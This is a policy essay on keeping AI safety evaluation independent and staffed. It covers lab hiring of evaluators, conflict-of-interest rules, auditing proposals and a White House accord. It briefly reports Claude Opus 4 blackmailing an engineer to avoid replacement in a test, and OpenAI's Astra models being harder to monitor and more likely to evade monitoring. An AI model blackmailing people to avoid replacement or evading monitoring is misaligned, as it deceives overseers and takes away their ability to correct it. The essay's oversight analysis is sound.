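The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The second reviewed Anthropic's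 August risk report. METR said the company had understated the acceleration.

The first finding may not have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Faster progress alarms people who worry about safety, but it may please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The criticism of the August report is stronger evidence of independence, because a company gains little from an outsider saying that it played down a risk. Anthropic is only one lab, and a lab that allows such a review may be more tolerant of criticism than others. The case shows that an evaluator in METR's position can contradict a lab, but not how often such evaluators have kept quiet.

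Anthropic still controlled much of what readers could see. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since the report was about the danger of moving too fast. But the redactions mean outsiders cannot check the estimate and have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes METR's ties to the labs more important.

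Hiring would have given Anthropic more control than this. If the people who did the work had joined the company in the summer, they might have reached the same conclusion about the August report, perhaps with better data, but Anthropic would have decided whether to publish the criticism.

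## Do evaluators achieve more inside a lab than outside it?

If METR's reviewers had worked at Anthropic in August, they could have objected to the company's risk report before it came out, but as outsiders they could only criticise it three months later. Many safety researchers join labs hoping for that kind of early influence, and some have resigned because they didn't get it.

### What a lab can offer

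Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the "best place in the world to do this research". That was reasonable, because a lab has its models before anyone else does, along with the records of how it trained them and enough computing power to train variants.

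If a new model hides its reasoning more often than the previous one did, an outside evaluator with two weeks' access can measure the difference. An employee can go back through saved versions of the model to find when the change began, train a small model without the suspected cause, and see whether the problem disappears. If it does, the employee can ask colleagues to change the next training run.

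Tomek Korbak did work of this kind at OpenAI. He helped investigate why the written reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder for people to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after OpenAI fired them. The three wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else".

Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had both worked at outside evaluation bodies, Balesni as a founding member of Apollo Research and Wang as a team lead at UK AISI. At OpenAI, Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which was later used in a petition for controlling the speed of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Balesni met board members and senior executives, whom an outsider would struggle to reach, to discuss what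 companies could jointly promise in order to keep their models monitorable.

This kind of influence may depend on keeping quiet. When the three denied leaking a story about Astra's design to The Information, one reason they gave was that the article had undermined their efforts to agree on limits between companies. An outside evaluator who learned the same facts might well have thought the public should know them.

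Leike left OpenAI partly because it did not reliably provide the computing power that had attracted him. The company had promised his team a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023, but he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He then joined Anthropic, so he did not object to working in labs in general.

Miles Brundage did object to working inside the industry. He had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. When he left in October 2024, he said that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him and that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

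Other researchers left with less explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety remained by that August, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in 2026. In a public letter quoted by 10News, he suggested that it had become difficult to ensure the organisation's principles really guided its actions.

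These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often. People who are content at a lab rarely publish a letter about it, and current employees may not feel free to complain.

### What insiders have found and changed

Labs do publish findings that embarrass them. According to a letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor than its earlier models and more likely to try to evade monitoring. The senator asked why the company had released it anyway, only weeks after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face. The admission gave him a specific issue to raise, but it did not prevent the release. A month later, the dismissed researchers were still urging OpenAI not to build models that were any harder to monitor.

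In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card describing its tests of Claude Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model read emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic's own staff had designed the test, and the company could have left it out of the system card.

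The same document reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic said this version had a bug that it had since fixed. Apollo could find and report the problem, but only Anthropic's staff could change the model.

Insiders may also have restrained a release in 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but at that stage the people who ran the tests and persuaded the company to act on them were probably employees.

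These cases show that evaluators can achieve something after they join a lab. But the two disclosures are public because the companies chose to publish them. Any finding that a lab suppressed would be missing from the record, so outsiders can't tell what share of unfavorable findings labs publish.

A job at a lab also doesn't guarantee evaluators enough time or a clear view of what is going on. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. When asked about the testing time, OpenAI pointed to its updated safety framework.

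### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

An evaluation team that joins a lab also has to consider how long the lab will keep it together. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Different people were now responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity, for example, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

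OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier account and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

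The two accounts agree that different senior people are responsible for different dangers and that Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness. He came from Anthropic in February and held the post for about five months before moving to research on AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts disagree on whether the people doing preparedness work still form a team.

That matters less than whether someone is responsible for combining the findings and can stop a release. A model might be only moderately worrying in biology and hacking, but much more worrying if it can also evade monitoring. If Jain has the authority to weigh these risks together, the work could continue much as before. OpenAI said in its statement that the research leaders report to her, but it did not say who can stop a release.

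There is also a reasonable case for spreading such a team out, because engineers can ignore a central group's warnings, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem while there is still time to change the design. TNW notes that many security organisations have made this change and considered it an improvement. The August slowdown came after the reorganisation, so OpenAI could evidently still restrain itself. But this is hardly a fair test of the new structure, because the reorganisation was only weeks old and the old team's people and habits were mostly still there.

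The preparedness team's leadership had already changed several times. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another role the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

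OpenAI closed three earlier groups. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, and the AGI Readiness team that October, when Brundage left. In early 2026 it closed a mission alignment team that was less than two years old and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

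Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board safety committee, said that other teams had taken over some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness after those teams ended. He said about 200 people were working on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running news report. Evaluators who joined OpenAI as a group could therefore expect the company to keep wanting their skills, but they could not count on keeping the same leader, agenda or colleagues.

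Individual employees are not secure either. Forlini reports that Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. If they are right, even a careful employee could not have been sure what was allowed.

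OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024, officially for leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him he would have been warned rather than fired if he had not also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

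Other labs can be just as abrupt. Meta, for example, let go of the people it hired from Virtue AI after about three months. By contrast, METR's staff would keep their jobs even if OpenAI stopped working with METR.

### Compared with whom?

Someone deciding whether to join a lab may ask whether they would achieve more there than in their present job. That leaves out two other people, namely the one the lab would otherwise have hired and the one who takes over the work outside. With both included, the net effect of a move is

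(I − I′) − (O − O′)

I is what the researcher achieves inside the lab, and I′ is what the lab's next-best candidate would have achieved there. O is what the researcher would have achieved by staying outside, and O′ is what their successor achieves outside.

Suppose, in invented units, that a researcher would achieve 10 at a lab and 7 at a nonprofit, while the lab's next choice would achieve 8 and the nonprofit's new recruit 6. If the researcher moves to the lab, the lab gains 2 and the nonprofit loses 1, so the net gain is 1, not the 3 we would get by comparing only the researcher's own achievements in the two places. Most individual moves probably have a small effect in either direction, because a lab that can pay well will usually find someone nearly as good, and a team that loses one member can train another.

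Now suppose the lab takes eight such people who already work together. Their shared experience makes them worth 100 to the lab, whereas eight separate recruits would have been worth 64, so the lab's evaluation work gains 36. Outside, the team would have achieved 70. If the nonprofit has to rebuild from nothing and achieves only 20 over the same period, the public loses 50 and the net effect is −14. If another outside group already runs similar tests and can expand to achieve 60, the public loses only 10 and the net effect is +26.

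A team can do good or harm by joining a lab, depending on who else can do its work. A group that runs the only public test of some danger should be much more reluctant to join than one of several groups running similar tests.

The formula still simplifies a good deal. The candidate whom the lab turned down may join an outside evaluator instead, which reduces the loss, while the nonprofit's new recruit leaves a gap in another organisation. We have no common unit for comparing a fault that an employee quietly fixes with one that the public learns about. Safety work inside a lab can also help it release more capable models sooner, so anyone who thinks the labs are already moving too fast would subtract something from I.

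A public critic gives up more than a tester by joining a lab. Much of a tester's skill is as useful inside as outside, because a good test finds the same fault in both places and the lab can then fix it. A critic's contribution is to say in public what a lab would prefer people not to hear, and an employee would have to give up most of that, at least about their own lab. Critics are also harder than testers to replace outside, because readers trust a particular person's record and a newcomer has to earn that trust. A critic who joins might still give good advice in private, but so might the person the lab would have hired instead.

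Some of the best-informed critics of AI labs have worked at one. In the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat published in full, current and former lab employees objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns publicly. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots, Fortune reported. A few years at a lab can therefore make someone a better critic later, provided they leave and have not signed away the right to speak.

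### Work for employees and work for outsiders

Employees are best placed to do work that requires constant access to a model and the ability to change it, such as testing it throughout training, tracing a fault to its cause, building monitoring systems, and trying out a repair. If the team is honest and the lab listens to it, the results can be good even if nobody outside sees them. For this work, the main drawback of a whole-team acquisition is the loss of evaluation capacity outside the lab.

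Someone the lab cannot direct or dismiss needs to answer questions such as whether the lab kept its promises, whether its model is safer than a competitor's, and whether its account of an accident was complete. An employee may know the answers best, but readers cannot tell a sincere reassurance from one the company required. An embedded assessor can answer some of these questions, within the limits of the agreement with the lab.

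OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in itself. But when Representative Casar questioned the company about its models' cybersecurity incidents of July 2026, it cited independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to Casar's office (2026). Casar still called the answer insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

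## Which safeguards would keep evaluation independent and staffed?

OpenAI could cite METR and Redwood Research to Representative Casar because many people believe both organisations are independent and competent. Some proposals would protect that independence, and others would give evaluators more colleagues, money or legal protection. The two aims can conflict, since a rule that keeps evaluators at a distance from the labs also makes the job less attractive.

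### Making people wait

A cooling-off period addresses the fear that evaluators go easy on a lab because they hope to work there. The best-known example is in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. An auditor can still become a client's finance chief immediately, but the client then has to use a different accounting firm for about a year.

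Research on auditors gives this rule mixed support. Menon and Williams found signs of a problem, as did Lennox, but Geiger and colleagues did not. All three studies used data from before the Act, so they can't show whether a one-year wait solved the problem. A year may also be too short to stop auditors from deferring to their firm's former partners, because those partners still have nearly as much credibility after thirteen months.

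Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study of federal payrolls is better evidence of what restrictions achieve. Their estimated effect on leniency is a small benefit for a rule that leads some officials to hold down their own pay.

If AI evaluation copied the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, METR could not assess a lab for a year after the lab hired one of its evaluators to run its safety team. A large company can switch to another big accounting firm, but the lab might have only one or two comparable evaluators to choose from. A lab that disliked METR's reports could even hire someone from METR to stop it from assessing the lab. The rule would not help if the lab hired the whole team, because METR would have no team left to do evaluations.

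A cooling-off period that applies to individuals avoids this. Brundage and colleagues want one both for people who leave a lab to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a lab. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The value of such a clause depends heavily on whom it covers. If it covered only the assessors working inside the lab, the director who edits their report could still take a job there the month after it came out.

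The usual objection to waiting periods is that they put off recruits. If an evaluator earns $350,000, the midpoint of the range METR advertised, and could earn $1 million at a lab, a year's wait would cost them $650,000. A recruit who sees a 30 per cent chance of making that move would give up $195,000 on average by accepting the condition, and might go straight to the lab instead. The evaluation organisation could pay people while they wait, but six months' pay for one departing evaluator would use up $175,000 that could go towards a replacement.

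A waiting period for people who move from a lab to an evaluator costs less money than one for people who move the other way, but it loses the evaluator more skill. People who come to METR from OpenAI, as Barnes and Cunningham did, know where a lab's records are likely to be thin. A rule could reasonably bar them from assessing their former employer for a time, but barring them from all evaluation would waste that knowledge.

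A waiting period before evaluators can join a lab would be hard to enforce against them in California, where an evaluator who had promised not to join OpenAI for a year could probably break the promise without penalty. The lab could instead promise not to hire the evaluator, but agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break antitrust law. The US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over such agreements in 2010. A promise tied to one assessment and lasting a few months would be easier to defend because it serves a purpose other than holding down pay.

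The most workable hiring restriction seems to be one where the lab agrees, as a condition of the assessment, not to recruit the people who assess it until some months after they publish. This would put the burden on the lab and apply to a whole team as easily as to one person.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much less burdensome than imposing a waiting period, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard relies mainly on disclosure. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each assessment. On it, they state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors.

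Bak-Coleman found three cases in which that question, or the checklist as a whole, missed an evaluator's tie to the company being evaluated. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Cunningham had recently left OpenAI when he worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention this. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o documentation before he co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

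The job talks are the most serious of these, because they show that a real evaluator has faced the conflict of interest described in the studies of credit analysts and patent examiners. Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told its readers more than the checklist asked for. Readers still had to guess whether the talks had made any difference. METR could have removed that doubt by taking the person off the project, which is called recusal. An organisation with 25 technical staff can do this unless the person is the only one who can run a particular test.

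AEF-1 could close much of this gap with two small changes, and the field would lose no evaluators. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and a similar period in AEF-1 would have covered Cunningham's job and Hewitt's consulting. Asking evaluators whether they are currently in talks about a job would cover the Anthropic case.

Investment by competitors is harder to deal with. AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that the investment has affected Goodfire's work. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a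 sensible rule for similar conflicts when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned. An AI evaluator with a similar tie could run tests but leave the conclusions to someone else.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. Redrafting could fix the first two problems but not the third, because every evaluator who works by a lab's permission hopes for more access, and readers learn nothing from a declaration that every evaluator makes. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls these evaluations captured. The examples show that conflicts of interest exist and that the checklist misses some, which is a good reason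 to revise it, but none shows that an evaluator softened a finding.

Some organisations have stricter policies. METR, for example, refuses money from labs. Transluce has an independence policy and will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest is a weaker safeguard, because a lab has good reason to object to an assessor with ties to a competitor but little reason to object to one who hopes to join the lab. A third party, such as the Forum, would be a better judge of conflicts of the second kind.

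### A profession of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a larger reform. Private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, with regulations and with good practice elsewhere.

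Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do the work that levels 3 and 4 require.

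Disclosing an evaluation's limits may not be enough, because a reader who learns that an evaluator had six weeks, a handful of models and no right to question most employees may not know how much to discount the result. A grade based on the levels would show this directly. It would also make it harder for a lab to advertise a shallow review as an audit.

To protect independence, the scheme would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would set standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect accounting firms. The most important financial question, how to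 pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit, remains open, and Brundage and colleagues say it needs urgent exploration.

The scheme borrows from finance and product testing, where similar institutions have existed for decades, but nobody has tried it on an AI lab. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it. They know better than most what an assessment involves, but they could also expect more work if companies adopted the scheme. Steps such as accreditation and inspection would also need skilled people, and inspectors who can judge an evaluation of a frontier model could usually be running one instead.

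Embedded assessments would add to the demand for evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that assessors see as much as lab staff who do similar work. Continuous assessments at five labs, each by a team of six like Apollo's at OpenAI, would occupy 30 evaluators all year. The paper acknowledges that evaluation capacity has to grow without a loss of expertise or independence.

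### Paying for more evaluators

Funding evaluation from a common pool could help keep it both independent and staffed. Such a pool was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. The labs could pay into a similar fund according to their size, and an independent board could commission the assessments. If each assessment took two person-years, assessing six companies once a year would take 12 person-years, or about $4.2 million in salaries at METR's midpoint. Computing and overheads would add to this, but the companies could easily afford even several times that amount.

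Gujarat's random assignment would be much harder to copy than its central fund, because it requires several auditors who can do the same job. If only one organisation has a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the board has nobody else to choose, and the lab knows in advance who will evaluate its model. For now, a central fund could stop labs from paying their evaluators directly, but the board often couldn't vary which evaluator a lab gets.

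Others want to avoid the labs' money altogether. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) proposes a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. They would test systems before and after release, try to replicate companies' safety claims and build public benchmarks. Ai2's dependence on one main backer suggests that having several funders matters.

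Using public or philanthropic money to pay each of 100 evaluators an extra $200,000 a year would cost $20 million a year, two-thirds of the yearly average of the federal and Nvidia award to Ai2's open-model project. A government could easily afford that, but the raise would not match the labs' best offers. Closing the gap of about $1.5 million a year between the top earners in industry and at universities would cost $150 million a year for 100 people. The $650 million Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal would cover that for a little over four years.

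Higher pay would keep evaluators who are fairly content outside the labs but would leave if the pay gap became absurdly large. It would not keep an eight-person team that a lab had decided to acquire, because the lab could raise its offer. A fund with $20 million a year might do better to hire about 57 more people at the midpoint of METR's pay range than to give raises to the 100 already there, if experienced evaluators had time to train the new hires.

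Public computing would solve less of the problem than its advocates sometimes imply. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that researchers who have none of their own depend on corporate partnerships. A public cluster would help evaluators who work with open models, but it can't run a closed model, because the lab keeps the weights. To test closed models without relying on the lab's generosity, evaluators need public money to pay the lab's prices. That is a strange way to spend it, but probably a worthwhile one.

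The US government's CAISI would struggle to recruit people METR wants, because the general federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, below METR's lowest advertised technical salary. Congress has let the SEC pay above that scale since 2002 and could make a similar exception for CAISI. However, some evaluators might decline a raise to avoid the limits that higher pay would place on their next job.

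More staff at CAISI would add capacity but less independence than one might expect. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which it extended to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A company can withdraw from such an agreement much as it can from one with METR, although withdrawing from one with a government body might do it more political harm. CAISI also concentrates on national security, and Hatheway points out that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

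### Legal protection for outside research

The cheapest way to get more people to test AI systems may be to ease their fear of being punished for it. A student who tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions may break its terms of use, lose the account and, in a bad case, receive a legal threat from the company. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith research that follows established practice.

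A safe harbour needs no salaries or new institution, and it would help the people whom no lab can hire all at once. It would also make it harder for a company to use access to its released products as leverage, because critics could keep their accounts without staying on good terms with the company. It would not help with unreleased models, which outsiders can evaluate only if the lab gives them access.

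The hard part is deciding who counts as a researcher, since someone looking for real weapons instructions would use the same prompts. Brundage and colleagues make protection conditional on following best practice. If best practice came to mean formal accreditation, the condition would protect METR, which already has agreements with the labs, but exclude the student. It might be better to base protection on what people do with the results, such as whether they report a dangerous flaw to the company before describing it in public.

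### Measures for whole-team acquisitions

The safeguards so far deal with pressures that exist whether or not labs hire whole teams. Measures aimed at those hires are less developed, and merger law helps little because it protects only competition.

A notification rule could be separate from merger law. For example, a lab might have to give 60 days' notice before taking on half the technical staff of any organisation that had tested frontier systems in the previous two years. This would give funders and other evaluators time to copy methods and find successors. The departures from Ai2 involved far less than half of its technical staff, so to cover such cases the threshold would have to apply to working groups rather than whole organisations.

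An authority that received such a notice could attach conditions, such as requiring the lab to let its new staff help their old organisation, as Microsoft did for Inflection. It could not force anyone to stay in a job, and it would be wrong to try.

Review could also deter people from starting commercial testing companies, because investors fund companies like Promptfoo partly in the hope that a large buyer will want them. If a regulator made those sales slow or uncertain, the field could lose more testers than the rule saved. This is a reason to require notice and light conditions instead of banning sales, and to exempt companies whose tools mainly help customers test their own products.

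Buyers readily promise to keep benchmarks and tools open, because they want good publicity when they announce the deal, but such promises, like OpenAI's about Promptfoo, are hard to enforce. The seller has more bargaining power before the sale closes than anyone will have afterwards, and could use it to transfer a benchmark's name, its private questions and the right to update it to a university or nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety already has a similar role in Humanity's Last Exam. The recipient would need money to maintain the benchmark, since DecodingTrust lapsed even though it remained open.

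Universities could limit how many members of one group go on leave at once. A department might let one of four professors who work on AI testing go to a lab, and ask the next to wait until the first returns or resigns. This would spread out the losses and give the remaining staff time to train others. Professors who badly want to go could still resign, but that would at least free the post. The limit would be unfair to whoever asked second, and it wouldn't help a nonprofit whose staff aren't entitled to such leave.

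Replacement funding deals with the harm most directly. In the earlier example, rebuilding a team of eight took twelve person-years, or about $4.2 million in pay at the midpoint of METR's salary range. That is a little less than Uber's gift to Carnegie Mellon and a very small part of what labs have paid for teams. A standing fund that could release this amount within weeks would also let the group make firm offers quickly, which Apollo could not do in its first year.

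The lab that hired the team is the obvious party to pay for rebuilding the group it weakened. The money should go through a fund the lab doesn't control, because a direct gift would tie the group to the lab financially. Even with funding, the group would need a year or more to rebuild its experience. During that time, the only real protection is another group that already runs a similar test, and funders can arrange that only before a team leaves.

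### The White House accord

The largest new source of demand for auditors is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an accord with AI companies alongside an executive order, and the vice president said at the event that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord contained four commitments but set no dates for them.

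The dates followed in early December, after the government's AI task force met the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

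The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies can abandon it without breaking any law. Microsoft, which took on the teams from Inflection and Ai2, is not one of the six companies.

The commitment to "hire an external auditor" does not specify who qualifies. METR could, but so could a consulting firm that had never tested a frontier model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI already counts its embedded assessments towards the accord, so the company may consider part of the work done. The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues would let readers distinguish an auditor who read the company's policies from one who examined its training records. California's new standards for verification bodies could eventually help with this, but they are unlikely to do so by the end of December.

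It also leaves open who pays, although the word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, auditors often cleared factories that broke the limit. Having companies pay also tends to exclude evaluators that refuse a lab's money, such as METR. Unless the companies accept unpaid auditors or pay through a pool, much of the new work will probably go to commercial firms.

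#### More auditors, or more competition for them

The accord can only increase competition for evaluators in December, because the companies set the deadline about four weeks in advance and nobody can train an evaluator in that time. If each of the six companies wanted a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, they would need 36 people, and perhaps only a few dozen people outside the labs have led an assessment of an unreleased model. The internal monitoring teams are due on the same day and require much the same skills. A company short of people with those skills could hire a whole evaluation team, so the accord also gives labs a new reason to employ the evaluators it was meant to bring in as outsiders.

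Over several years, the demand could well enlarge the pool, because a paid profession with a clear career path would attract some new PhDs who now see only a handful of nonprofit jobs. In the earlier example, 20 people joined each year, 15 per cent left, and the pool settled at about 133. If the accord doubled recruits to 40 a year but also led labs to recruit so hard that 25 per cent left each year, the pool would still grow to 160. With only 25 recruits a year and the same departure rate, it would shrink to 100.

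Those figures include anyone outside the labs, so they stay the same when someone moves from METR to an auditing firm that a lab pays, even though the move makes the pool more dependent on the labs. The Frontier Model Forum says one use of outside assessors is to add capacity during intensive testing. This helps the lab, but it is closer to temporary staffing than to an audit.

Which of these outcomes is more likely depends largely on whether employers expect the demand to last. Training is slow, and an auditing firm will pay for it if it expects to have clients for years. A voluntary pledge with no completion date gives it little assurance of that. A firm that needs a team by the end of December can build one fastest by hiring people who already work at METR, Apollo or Transluce. Multi-year contracts, or a law requiring audits, would make it more worthwhile to train new evaluators.
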